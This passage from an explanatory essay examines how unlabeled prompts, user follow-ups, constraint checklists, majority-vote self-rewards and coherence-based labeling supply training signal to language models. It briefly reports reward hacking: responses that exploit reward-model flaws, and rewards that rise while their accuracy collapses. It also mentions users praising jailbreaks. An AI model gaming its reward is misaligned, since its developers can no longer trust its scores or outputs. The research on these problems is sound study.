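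When the categories didn't match, some models did worse than a model trained with no unlabeled pictures. This can happen with pseudo-labeling, one of the methods Oliver and colleagues tested, in which the model predicts a category for each unlabeled picture and then trains on its confident predictions. If its only categories are six animals and the picture shows a truck, any confident prediction will be wrong. They didn't readjust the training settings for the mismatched pictures, and they note that this might have reduced the harm.

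In a digit-recognition task with 1,000 labels, even well-matched unlabeled pictures generally helped only until there were about 80,000, after which performance leveled off. Pseudo-labeling results seemed to get slightly worse as the number of unlabeled pictures grew.

Shen, Liu and colleagues at ByteDance (2025) found a similar limit with prompts in *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. When they added five million prompts to an original set of one million, their smaller model's overall test score stayed at 37.7.

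For about 90% of the new prompts, the reward model rated the language model's response above a reference answer. The researchers read those responses and found that many exploited flaws in the reward model and were worse than the reference. They therefore kept only the 10% of new prompts with the lowest scores, after adjusting for the type of task, and added them to the original million. This improved on the original set, but keeping 20% or 50% of the new prompts worked less well than keeping 10%.

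Shen and colleagues also changed the order of training, starting with coding prompts, then adding mathematics, and finally the other tasks. Automatic checks of code and comparisons with known mathematical answers are harder to exploit than a general reward model. With both changes, the smaller model's score rose from 37.7 to 38.8. Human evaluators' scores for a larger model rose from 64.4 to 67.6. Part of the benefit came from better feedback on the coding and mathematics tasks, which often had known answers, and not just from the prompts.

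Low scores don't always identify good prompts. In *R.I.P*, Yu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assumed that poor prompts lead to low-quality responses that vary widely. Their method filters prompts by the quality of the rejected response and the gap in reward between the preferred and rejected responses. For Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, *R.I.P* reports improvements of 9.4% on AlpacaEval2 and 8.7% on Arena-Hard, two tests of chat ability.

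This filter seems to conflict with the ByteDance method, which keeps prompts with low scores, and with GRPO, which needs rewards to differ. But the methods use different response sources, so the same signal can have different causes. A wide spread of rewards may mean that a mathematics problem is at the right level, or that a request is too vague to answer well. A high score may reflect a good response or a flaw in the reward model. The value of a prompt therefore depends on the model being trained and on what scores its responses, so counting prompts is a poor way to measure their influence.

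## What the wording of prompts says about the wanted answer

Someone who asks a chatbot for a birthday message "in under 50 words" has already supplied one standard for judging the answer. A program can use it to score a 40-word message above a 90-word one without anyone reading either. The wording of an unlabeled prompt can therefore affect r(x, y), the reward for a response, as well as which prompts the model is trained on.

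A single constraint in a prompt can settle many comparisons between responses, while an annotator who compares one pair settles only that pair. Suppose a prompt asks for a birthday message within a length limit, and a model writes ten, four of which are short enough. Of the 45 possible pairs, the limit settles the 24 that contain one short message and one long one.

### Constraints, examples and drafts inside prompts

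*MulDimIF* (2025) sorts explicit constraints into content, format, language and length. A user who asks for a recipe without nuts, as a table, in Polish, in no more than ten lines, sets all four. To evaluate InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues had contractors record whether each response satisfied the constraints in its prompt, such as a two-paragraph limit. Zhang and colleagues found that "please write in English language" was a characteristic phrase in ShareGPT. The odd wording suggests that many users copied it from a template, so its frequency may show little about what each of them wanted.

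Quality criteria are harder to check. "Explain inflation so that a ten-year-old would understand it" describes the audience, but a program can't check whether the explanation succeeds, so a person or a model has to judge the response. *SEQUOR* (2026), a test of how well models follow constraints over several turns, classifies requests about tone and audience as style rules.

A prompt with worked examples gives more information about the wanted answer than an instruction alone, because it includes finished answers. A user might write: "Turn complaints into polite requests. 'You're late again' becomes 'Could you please arrive by nine?' Now do 'This soup is cold.'" The user has shown how to rewrite one complaint, and the model has to rewrite another in the same way. OpenAI had contractors write three kinds of prompt for InstructGPT, one of which combined an instruction with several pairs of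 queries and responses. Customers could also specify tasks through examples, so some of the 31,144 customer prompts that OpenAI used without human labels probably contained human-written answers, although the model wasn't trained to reproduce them.

A pasted draft can be almost as informative. If a user writes "Make this email friendlier: 'Send me the report today,'" the draft settles the subject, language and approximate length of the answer. By giving the instruction, the user has in effect judged that a friendlier email with the same content would be better. Requests to rewrite something made up 6.6% of the customer prompts that OpenAI's contractors classified. Not all of them asked for an improved draft, since one of the paper's example prompts asks for a play's summary to be turned into the outline of a commercial.

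Prompts can also contain assumptions about the assistant. "Since you can't open links, I've pasted the article below" assumes a limit on its abilities, while "What did you think of last night's match?" assumes that it watches football. Some of these assumptions are false, and Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT sometimes treated a false premise as true. Such assumptions are better evidence of what users expect than of what a developer wants, unless the developer chose the prompts to represent the assistant's job, as under strong sampling.

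It is hard to find counts of chat prompts that contain constraints, worked examples or presuppositions. Basmov, Goldberg and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Prompts in the Wild*, used a model to divide 57,640 prompts from public software projects into about 395,000 instructions, roughly seven per prompt. But programmers wrote those prompts for repeated use and had reason to be precise. Chat users vary more. Mehri, Laban and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors*, note that some leave their requests underspecified while others state every constraint.

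*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) provides the nearest measure for chats, an automatic score of how specific each prompt is. Random prompts averaged 0.24 out of 1 in WildChat and 0.31 in LMSYS-Chat-1M. A prompt can be specific without containing a constraint, so these scores are only a rough guide.

### Rewards built from instructions

Researchers were turning instructions into rewards before chatbots became popular. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning Informed by Natural Language* (2019) describes systems that learned to recognize whether an agent had reached the goal stated in an instruction, then rewarded the agent if it had. With language models, a few lines of code can check the simplest constraints in a prompt, such as a word count or a format, without any learning.

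Ren, He and colleagues (2025), in *Instructions are all you need*, extended this approach to constraints that code can't check. They took 3,000 instructions from existing collections and had GPT-4o add up to five constraints to each. For a constraint on style, such as adding "in the style of a news report" to "Describe a sunset," the model being trained answered the instruction once with the constraint and once without it. The researchers assumed that only the answer written with the constraint satisfied it. They trained a reward model on many such pairs, and in a check, the pairs' labels closely matched human judgments.

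During reinforcement learning, each response to an instruction with k constraints received the average of its scores:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + … + rₖ) / k.

On a scale from 0 to 1, a response that fully met three of four constraints and failed the other scored 0.75. On IFEval, which tests whether models follow instructions that a program can check, this training raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score from 73.8 to 83.0 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's from 73.9 to 78.9.

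Ren and colleagues call the method label-free and write that their self-supervision covers "the outputs and labels, not the instructions." This is an unusually direct statement of the view that prompts aren't supervision. But the instructions contained the criteria for scoring the responses, and a stronger model had written those criteria. The training set also included 4,501 mathematics problems and 1,929 science questions, which the researchers scored by whether the answer was correct. So only the constraint-following part of the method is label-free, and only if the constraints don't count as labels.

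*RECAST* (2025) reverses the usual order by starting from an existing response and writing constraints that it already satisfies. Eight rules cover properties such as length, so a 200-word answer might lead to the constraint "Use around 200 words." A developer who later deleted the response and kept the prompt would still have a record of the response's approximate length.

Neither method relied on constraints that users had written for their own purposes. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) used 130,000 instructions from WildChat. A large model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, turned each one into a list of yes-or-no questions and gave each question a weight of up to 100. The same model then scored responses on each question 25 times, and the researchers averaged the scores. If a program could check a requirement exactly, they averaged its verdict with the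 model's score. A response's overall score was

r(x, y) = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of question i and sᵢ is the response's score on it, from 0 to 100.

One user asked for a sentence with the word "dense." The checklist gave a weight of 100 to containing the word and 75 to being a coherent, grammatical sentence. A clumsy sentence that contains the word might score 100 on the first item and 40 on the second, for a weighted average of (100 × 100 + 75 × 40) / 175, or about 74. A perfect sentence without the word gets about 43. The clumsy sentence therefore becomes the preferred response, mainly because of one word in the user's request.

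The researchers kept the 40% of pairs whose responses differed most on at least one question, then trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the resulting preferences. They compared several sources of preferences:

| How the large model judged responses | IFEval (average) | InFoBench | FollowBench (all constraints met) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 77.3 | 78.1 | 71.4 |
| Without a checklist | 75.2 | 76.1 | 70.3 |
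| With a checklist based on the instruction alone | 76.9 | 84.3 | 72.8 |
| With a checklist also based on sample responses | 78.6 | 84.1 | 75.3 |

InFoBench and FollowBench include more open-ended constraints than IFEval. On InFoBench, the checklist based on the instruction alone led to a score 8.2 points higher than the same judge did without a checklist. The judge had the user's instruction in both cases, so the checklist added no information from the user but made the judge apply what was already there. Criteria in a prompt can evidently go unused if the response source gives them little weight.

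The gains on the other two tests depended more on the sample responses, which the large model used to work out how an answer might fail, so that part of the signal came from the model. When a user asked how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, the checklist included a question about conciseness, although the user hadn't asked for a concise answer.

In early experiments, models sometimes described the answer they were supposed to give instead of giving it, so the researchers also added a general rule to every checklist that the response must address the request directly and suit its context. Self-alignment research already counts written principles like this as human supervision.

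Checklists were also weak on safety. On RewardBench, which tests whether scores match existing preferences, checklist scores ranked the preferred response higher in 71.4% of safety comparisons, against 93.0% for a specialized reward model. This is unsurprising, because someone who asks for help breaking into a neighbor's wifi doesn't add that the assistant should refuse. Users' constraints can supply some of the standards for judging helpfulness, but a developer still needs another source of standards for requests that an assistant shouldn't satisfy.

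### Feedback in follow-up messages

A user who replies "No, shorter" has given the model a new prompt and judged its previous response. That judgment remains in the data if a developer deletes the model's responses and keeps the user's messages. A collection described as "prompts only" can therefore contain human feedback, which counts as supervision even if supervision is defined narrowly as human judgment.

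Estimates of how often users give feedback depend heavily on what counts as feedback. In *WildFeedback*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 search WildChat for nine signs of satisfaction, such as thanks, and nine of dissatisfaction, such as a request for revision. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4o and a broader category that included clarifying or refining a request. Liu and colleagues read a small sample themselves and also counted rephrased requests.

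| Study | What the researchers counted in WildChat | Share with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 conversations with more than one turn | About 12.8% |
| Jin and colleagues | All user messages, including opening ones | 26.5% with corrections or refinements, 1.3% with praise |
| Liu and colleagues | The second user message in each of 34 conversations | 30 of 34 |

The 12.8% figure comes from adding 13,582 conversations with dissatisfaction to 5,447 with satisfaction, so the true share is lower if some had both. Opening messages can't react to an earlier answer in the same chat, and when they are excluded, the figures from Jin and colleagues imply that about 38% of follow-ups contained feedback. The 34 conversations had about six follow-ups each, far more than usual, and users give more feedback as conversations continue. Jin and colleagues put the share of corrections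 and refinements at 83% after the fifth turn. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) reports that newer conversations tend to contain more feedback than older ones.

This feedback is hard to detect automatically. When Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini classify every follow-up in their sample, it found only 36% of the messages with feedback, and 39% of the messages it marked as feedback contained none. GPT-4 did better for Shi and colleagues. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, it scored 0.69 against human annotators for satisfaction and 0.50 for dissatisfaction. The annotators agreed with one another about as well.

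Simpler methods can misread users. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) treats words such as "thanks" and "continue" as positive and "incorrect" and "redo" as negative, so "Thanks, but redo it" would produce both signals. *WildReward* (2026) has a model grade the user's reaction. If the reaction is unclear, as in "Okay, next question," the model may grade the response instead, and the label then reflects the model's own assessment.

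Even correctly identified praise can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that users often praised a model for not refusing an inappropriate request. In LMSYS-Chat-1M, many of the prompts that led to praise were jailbreak attempts. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) had earlier tested several signals of users' approval. Choosing responses that users were likely to answer produced the most controversial messages, possibly because provocation kept people talking.

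### Training on what users say next

Shi and colleagues turned complaints into preference labels. GPT-4 summarized what the user wanted, such as a more concise answer, and wrote a new response, which they labeled as preferred over the original. Training on these pairs raised the score of a small model, Phi 3, from 24.3% to 34.9% on AlpacaEval 2, a chat test. But training without user feedback, on UltraFeedback prompts with responses that GPT-4 wrote and judged, raised it to 32.5%. Another model, Qwen 2, scored slightly higher with the UltraFeedback training (40.6%) than with the complaints (39.4%). The prompts also differed between the two training sets, so the comparison doesn't isolate the value of the complaints.

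A separate check shows more clearly that the complaints contained useful information. GPT-4 did not reliably prefer the responses written to suit users until the researchers told it what those users had wanted, so a model judging by general standards would have missed some of these preferences.

Liu and colleagues got mixed results from training on user complaints. They had GPT-4o-mini write new responses to prompts that had drawn complaints, either with or without using the complaint, and trained a small chatbot on each set. With WildChat data, the chatbot trained on responses that used the complaint scored 6.86 on MT-Bench, a test of short questions, compared with 6.38 for the other chatbot. On WildBench, which has longer and more complex requests, it scored 23.4, compared with 28.0. The researchers suggest that WildBench requests are already well specified, so training a model to infer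 unspoken wishes may make it follow the wording less closely.

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, avoided separate labels altogether. Their method compares how likely the model was to write each token before and after it sees the user's next message. If x is the conversation so far, o is the next message and yᵢ is a token of the response, the training signal is

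Aᵢ = log π(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log π(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

Suppose the model gives "Hey" a 20% chance of opening an email. The user then asks for a more formal version, and given that request, the model gives "Hey" only a 5% chance. The signal is log(0.05/0.20), or about −1.4, so training makes "Hey" less likely in similar emails. If the user instead asks an unrelated question, such as what 27 × 4 is, the probabilities barely change and the model learns almost nothing.

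They trained Qwen3-8B on about 14,000 conversations from WildFeedback, which Shi and colleagues had selected for signs of feedback. Its score rose from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 83.9 to 85.0 on IFEval. With 14,000 random WildChat conversations, the scores rose to 50.7 and 84.5, but the score on hard mathematics and coding prompts fell from 14.0 to 13.4. Unselected logs thus contained a weaker but usable signal. When trained on the selected conversations, the smaller Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval 2 but lost 1.2 on the hard prompts.

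Researchers disagree about whether to call this supervision. Kleine Buening and colleagues describe learning from conversations "without explicit supervision," while Jin and colleagues say human interaction offers "scalable, effective supervision." Both teams trained models using users' reactions in WildChat conversations. The first description is defensible because of the word "explicit," since nobody asked the users for ratings. But a person who writes "I said YES or NO only" has evaluated an output, and a count of human judgments should include that message.

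Jin and colleagues also show how users' messages can still carry feedback after the responses are removed. They kept only the users' messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new assistant turns. They had the model revise unsatisfactory answers using the users' follow-up messages, and treated each revision as better than the original. A user's complaint about ChatGPT could therefore be paired with a Llama answer the user had never seen. The researchers discarded revisions that a reward model scored below the original, which should have removed some of these mismatches.

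Their mathematics experiment used simulated users, whose messages pointed to steps in solutions that human annotators had already marked as wrong. Accuracy rose from 26.5% to 31.8%, but the messages were human labels rewritten as conversation. Real users may react differently. Mehri and colleagues compared 24 simulators with WildChat users and found that the simulators matched people's requests relatively well but differed more in communication style and in how they carried on a conversation.

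SALMON used only the first message of each ShareGPT conversation, which excluded complaints that users made in follow-ups. A first message can still contain a complaint if the user has pasted in an answer from another chat, but this is probably much rarer. Constraints, worked examples and drafts remain, because users often include them in the first message. Constitutional AI's prompts also included crowdworkers' later messages, which could contain reactions to earlier answers.

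### Whether sharing a chat is an endorsement

ShareGPT contained only conversations that someone had chosen to share. If people shared good answers more often than poor ones, their choices were a mild judgment of ChatGPT's responses. For example, if 60% of answers are good, and users share 2% of the good ones and 1% of the poor ones, good answers make up 1.2 / (1.2 + 0.4), or 75%, of what they share. A developer who trained on those responses, as Vicuna's did, would benefit from this selection without seeing any ratings.

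Discarding the responses removes most of the endorsement, since a user who liked ChatGPT's wedding speech hasn't judged a new model's version. But the prompts have still been selected, just as ImageNet's images had been when researchers removed the category names. The collection would contain more of the requests that ChatGPT handled well and fewer of those it handled badly, which might be the ones a new assistant most needs to practice.

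Sharing a chat is also an ambiguous sign of approval, because people may share one when the answer is useful, when it is absurd, or when a colleague needs to see it. The praise for jailbreaks in LMSYS-Chat-1M suggests that users can sincerely approve of behavior a developer doesn't want. LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat recorded conversations whether or not users shared them, so comparing them with ShareGPT might show whether people are more likely to share some kinds of prompts. But the sites also attracted different users, and a difference in prompts alone wouldn't show whether the people who shared them liked the answers.

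## When the model supplies the missing labels itself

The question "What is the sum of the first 20 odd numbers?" contains no constraint, draft or complaint that a developer could turn into a reward. A model can still improve by training on it, without being shown the correct answer, if it already answers 400, which is correct, more often than any other number. The developer treats the model's most common answer as the label and rewards responses that match it. The prompt then brings out an ability the model already has, so it is hard to say how much the prompt contributed to the improvement.

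### Rewarding the most common answer

In *TTRL* (2025), Zuo, Zhang and colleagues trained models this way on the questions from mathematics and science tests. They called the method test-time reinforcement learning because the model trains on a test's questions, without the answers, before taking the same test.

For each question, the model writes 64 responses. A program extracts the final answers, finds the most common one, and gives a reward of 1 to the responses that reached it and 0 to the rest. This is called majority voting, although the winning answer may have far fewer than half the votes. The researchers then train the model on 32 of the responses with GRPO and repeat the process with the updated model.

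GRPO weights each response by

A = (r − m) / s,

where r is its reward, and m and s are the average and standard deviation of the rewards in its group. A positive weight makes the response more likely, and a negative one makes it less likely. Suppose a model answers the question about odd numbers ten times:

| Final answer | Votes if the majority is right | Weight of each response | Votes if the majority is wrong | Weight of each response |
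|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 (correct) | 6 | +0.82 | 2 | −0.65 |
| 420 | 2 | −1.22 | 3 | +1.53 |
| Other numbers, all different | 2 | −1.22 | 5 | −0.65 |

If the majority answer is right, each response gets the same reward an answer key would have given it. But if the majority answer is 420 and the correct answer is 400, training makes 420 more likely and 400 less likely. Half the rewards are still correct, because the five scattered wrong answers receive nothing.

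Scattered errors were common on AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems. At the start of training, the most common answer from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, was right for only 37% of the problems, but 92% of the rewards were right. The 92% partly reflects how rarely the model was right. It initially solved 12.9% of the problems, so a rule that never rewarded any answer would have been right about 87% of the time and taught the model nothing.

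The gains were nevertheless large, especially for Qwen models:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 12.9 → 40.2 | 35.6 → 68.1 | 46.7 → 83.4 | 29.1 → 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9 → 23.3 | 34.8 → 56.6 | 60.5 → 80.5 | 31.8 → 33.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.9 → 46.7 | 57.8 → 69.1 | 82.3 → 89.3 | 48.1 → 53.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 4.6 → 10.0 | 23.3 → 32.3 | 48.6 → 63.7 | 30.8 → 34.1 |
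| Mistral-Nemo-Instruct | 0.8 → 0.0 | 15.4 → 24.8 | 40.8 → 51.0 | Not reported |

AMC and MATH-500 are also mathematics tests. GPQA consists of multiple-choice science questions, and the gains on it may be small partly because wrong answers can't scatter widely among only a few options.

On MATH-500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned almost as well from majority votes among its own answers as from the correct answers to the same questions. Models could also become more accurate than their original majority votes. On AMC, a smaller Qwen model's average response ended up scoring more than 20 points higher than its initial majority vote, because the votes improved along with the model.

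The benefit depended on what the model could already do. Zuo and colleagues divided MATH-500 by difficulty. The smaller model started with similar accuracy on the easiest and hardest problems (25.9% and 22.3%), and training raised these figures to 71.2% and 39.2%. The researchers concluded that the model lacked the knowledge to learn from the harder problems. Some of the gain on the easiest problems may also have come from learning to finish an answer within the 3,072-token limit, since the average response to them shrank from 2,339 tokens to 624.

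### When the majority is wrong

Later researchers found that the average scores concealed losses. *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) tracked individual problems while three models were trained. Only 0.7% of problems went from unsolved to solved, while accuracy fell on 21.6%. Overall scores rose mainly because the models became more consistent on problems they already solved often.

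The losses varied greatly by model. On MATH-500, accuracy fell on 53.8% of problems for Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, but on only 0.8% for Qwen3-4B. Llama's average score still rose from 43.9 to 52.1. Among the problems it got wrong by the end, the correct answer won about 58% of the early votes and almost none by the final third of training. Once a wrong answer was winning the vote, the model rarely recovered, because each round of training made that answer more common.

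GRPO can make this worse. In the invented example, a wrong answer with three votes has a weight of 1.53, nearly twice the 0.82 that the correct answer gets with six votes. Yu, He and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Signal Amplification in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* that this extra weight for rare answers suits training with an answer key, where a rare success is valuable. With majority voting, when few responses are rewarded, the model is unsure and the label is less reliable. When they gave every rewarded response the same weight, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B's score on AIME 2024 rose from 15.8 to 20.6.

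Longer training is riskier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys research on faulty rewards, including a study of rewards that models generate for themselves. When that study's researchers used large training sets instead of small tests, every such reward eventually made performance collapse, usually within about 1,000 training steps. In one run with majority voting, reward accuracy fell from about 80% to 48% while the average reward kept rising.

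A few outside checks can prevent much of this damage. In one experiment Gupta and Joshi describe, correct labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse, but only if researchers chose which problems to label rather than picking them at random. Another method accepted a majority answer only if a program could verify a proof of it, and did about as well as training with correct answers (averaging 35.40 against 35.56 across nine tests).

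### Training on some of the questions

Training may not require every question to draw out an ability the model already has. Li, Yue and Gao (2026), in *SelectTTRL*, applied TTRL to 35% of the questions in each test, then scored the model on all of them. To choose the questions, they used the model's internal activity during one response to estimate whether it was likely to solve each one, and skipped those that looked easiest or hardest.

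The results were mixed. Qwen3-8B's average score on MATH-500 was 87.2 after training on all the questions, 86.6 with the selected 35%, and 86.7 with a random 35%. Selection mattered more on AIME 2024, where the corresponding scores were 40.4, 38.8 and 36.0. Li and colleagues emphasize a different measure, based on a single response to each question, on which selection beat full training by 43.3 to 36.7, a difference of two problems out of 30.

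Selection also reintroduced labels, because the researchers used labeled questions from TruthfulQA to learn which internal activity indicates a correct answer. Under the rule that Perez and colleagues proposed for few-shot learning, those labels count even though the model never trained on them.

### Gains from random rewards

The strongest evidence that the model contributes more than the training signal comes from an experiment with meaningless rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a large collection of mathematics questions and changed only the rule for rewarding its responses:

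| What earned a reward | Gain on MATH-500, in points |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| A common answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| The result of a coin flip | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required format | 13.8 |

Training on a single question with its correct answer produced a gain of 26.0 points, so the number of questions also mattered surprisingly little.

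Random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models and sometimes made them worse. Shao and colleagues also reran TTRL and found that it often failed to help models outside the Qwen family, but Zuo and colleagues report gains for Llama and Mistral models. The teams used different training settings, and Lin's group also found a gain for a Llama model, so majority voting probably helps some non-Qwen models, though less than it helps Qwen.

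The advantage of correct labels was clearer on AIME 2025, whose questions are newer than the models' training data. The other rewards changed the score there by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

### Why random rewards helped Qwen

In the 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues attribute the gain from random rewards to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how far an update can change a token's probability. The rewards themselves should have no effect on average, because a coin flip favors any given response as often as it penalizes it. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the effect of clipping with a limit of 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 can move between 0.4 and 0.6, and if random updates carry it past either limit, the average update pushes it back. For a token with a probability of 0.85, the upper limit is 1.02, which no probability can reach,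 so only the lower limit can take effect. As a result, random rewards tend to make likely tokens even more likely.

This would help a model whose existing habits are good. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes computer code while solving a problem, although it can't run the code. Its answers were right 60.9% of the time when it wrote code and 28.0% of the time when it didn't. Training with any of the uninformative rewards raised the share of responses containing code from 65% to about 90% or more.

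The change in this habit can't explain the whole gain, at least if the accuracy of each kind of response stayed the same. At 65%, overall accuracy would be

0.65 × 60.9 + 0.35 × 28.0 ≈ 49.4%.

Accuracy would be about 57.6% if 90% of responses contained code, and only 60.9% if all of them did. Even the higher figure is a gain of less than 12 points, while random rewards produced a gain of 21.4 points.

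Wu and colleagues argue that the Qwen model had memorized much of the test. When they gave it the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it reproduced the rest word for word for 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. Qwen also answered 53.6% of the incomplete problems correctly, while Llama answered 2.4%. On a newer test, neither model could complete any of the problems. Random rewards may therefore have made Qwen more likely to repeat answers it had seen.

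To test this, they generated new arithmetic problems with five or ten steps. Correct rewards improved Qwen steadily, random rewards gave unstable results, and rewarding worse answers made its performance collapse. This is good evidence that random rewards don't teach arithmetic, but the comparison somewhat favors the correct rewards because those rewards gave partial credit for close answers. Qwen also assigned lower probabilities to tokens in these problems, so clipping alone would predict a weaker effect.

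If memorization explains the gains, TTRL's questions were unlabeled only in the sense that their answers had been removed. People had published solutions to many of them, and the model may have already learned those solutions. The questions would then prompt it to recall human labels.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, a separate team, argue that what matters is whether the model is already good at the task, whether or not it has seen the test. They measured this by checking how often at least one of several attempts was correct. These are some of their scores for Qwen2.5-7B:

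| Reward | MATH-500 | Operation | SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40.8 | 27.2 | 1.5 |
| Random | 57.5 | 53.6 | 10.2 |
| Most common answer | 69.4 | 56.4 | 2.8 |
| Correct answer | 71.0 | 82.4 | 42.6 |

Random rewards nearly doubled the model's score on Operation, a set of reasoning problems that it could often solve within several attempts but couldn't reproduce from partial text. This gain is hard to explain by memorization. Random rewards also raised Llama's score from 60.4 to 69.2. But the models had trained on puzzles from another collection, so part of the gain may reflect something general, such as giving answers in the expected form. Random rewards also helped somewhat on SynLogic, a set of logic puzzles at which Qwen was initially very poor, and this fits the explanation less well.

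Some of the original gain may come from a low starting score. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that Qwen's base models score much lower when questions are in the standard chat format, and that much of the apparent improvement only restores the score they get without it. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that before researchers claim a gain in reasoning, the trained model should at least outscore the untrained model with a few worked examples in its prompt.

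The dispute is still open. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the effect to particular layers of the model and supports the memorization explanation, but its tests assume that questions the model got wrong before training and right afterwards had leaked into its earlier training data. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) finds that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied a model's responses are and carries little useful information. Gupta and Joshi note that the studies used different prompts, clipping settings and models. On all these accounts, though, most of the gain from random rewards depends on something the model had acquired before this training.

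### Finding labels that fit together

Majority voting needs short answers that a program can compare, so it can't be used to judge which of two career plans is better. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025), from a group led by Anthropic researchers, introduced a method for such judgments called Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM). ICM starts with a set of unlabeled claims, such as "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for the true-or-false labels that are most coherent together according to a base model.

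The score for a set of labels D is

U(D) = α Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, the other labeled claims) − I(D),

where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ is its label, and P is the probability the model gives that label after reading all the other claims with theirs. I(D) counts contradictions, such as labeling both "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" as true. The constant α, initially 50, sets the balance between the two parts.

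Suppose the model labels the claims "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13" and "9 + 4 = 13" as true, false and true. It might give each label a probability of 0.9 after seeing the other two claims and their labels, so the first part of the score is 50 × 3 × log 0.9, or about −16. If the labels are true, true and false, the probabilities might be only 0.4, which lowers the first part to about −137. The score also includes a penalty for accepting two different answers to the same sum.

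Without the penalty for contradictions, the model could make its labels easy to predict by calling everything true. On preference data, this almost always happened when the researchers removed the penalty.

A thousand claims have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ possible sets of labels, so ICM can't try them all. It typically begins with eight random labels, adds or revises one label at a time, and repairs contradictions as they appear. It keeps changes that improve the score and occasionally accepts one that doesn't, which helps it recover from early mistakes.

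Llama base models trained on ICM's labels did as well on tests of truthfulness and mathematical correctness as those trained on the correct labels. ICM's labels worked better than crowdworkers' labels on comparisons of helpfulness and harmlessness. In another test, the model had to guess which of two blog posts a man had written. ICM reached 80% accuracy, the same as training with the true labels, while human annotators reached 60%.

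To train an assistant, the researchers then took nearly 400,000 comparisons from the data used for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and discarded the human preferences. ICM labeled 6,000 of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on those labeled the rest. The final reward model scored 75.0% on RewardBench, against 72.2% for one trained on the human preferences. The assistant trained with it won 60% of its matchups against the assistant trained with human supervision. Another Anthropic reward model scored those matchups, so the result doesn't show directly that people would prefer the new assistant. Both assistants did much worse than the released Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was trained for much longer.

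### What ICM still takes from people

Wen and colleagues also built a task that ICM could not solve. They generated pairs of poems in which only one poem mentioned the sun, and always counted that poem as the better one. The model was told only to judge which poem was better, and ICM did no better than chance. Nothing in the pairs indicated that mentioning the sun mattered, though a single written principle could have supplied this information.

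ICM had such help in its other tasks. The instruction to choose the "more helpful, harmless, and honest" response identified which of the model's many distinctions the researchers wanted, as the labels did in Castelli and Cover's problem. In a summary on Anthropic's website, Wen and colleagues acknowledge that people still have to provide a task description or a set of principles, because ICM offers only limited control over the finished model. They also expect people to check whether the model has interpreted the principles as intended.

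"Unsupervised" here means without labels. Each comparison already included two candidate responses as well as the prompt. Someone had chosen how to produce those responses and which ones to pair, and these choices determined which differences the reward model could learn. If both responses to a medical question gave a dose, for example, that comparison couldn't teach the model to withhold one. The results show that a model can replace human judges on an existing set of comparisons, but not how well the method would work if developers had only the users' requests.

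ICM may also find a coherent pattern that isn't the intended one. Critics of earlier methods had pointed out that many features of a text can satisfy simple consistency rules. Wen and colleagues reply that their method is stricter because it also requires labels to predict one another. It still favors whatever distinction is most prominent to the model, and a widely shared misconception could be as coherent as the truth. Their success on TruthfulQA is encouraging because that test targets common misconceptions, but the 8-billion-parameter Llama model did somewhat worse there with ICM's labels than with correct ones.

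### How much the questions contributed

Comparing models on the same questions helps separate the two sources of information. Shao and colleagues used the same training questions and random rewards for every model, yet Qwen gained much more than Llama. Most of that difference must come from Qwen's earlier training rather than from the questions.

*Mirage or Method?* gives a rough measure of what correct labels add. Models trained with correct labels scored 1.6 points higher on MATH-500 than models trained with majority votes, and 39.8 points higher on SynLogic. Both methods used the same questions within each subject, so the questions alone were nearly enough where the model was already capable, but helped little where it wasn't.

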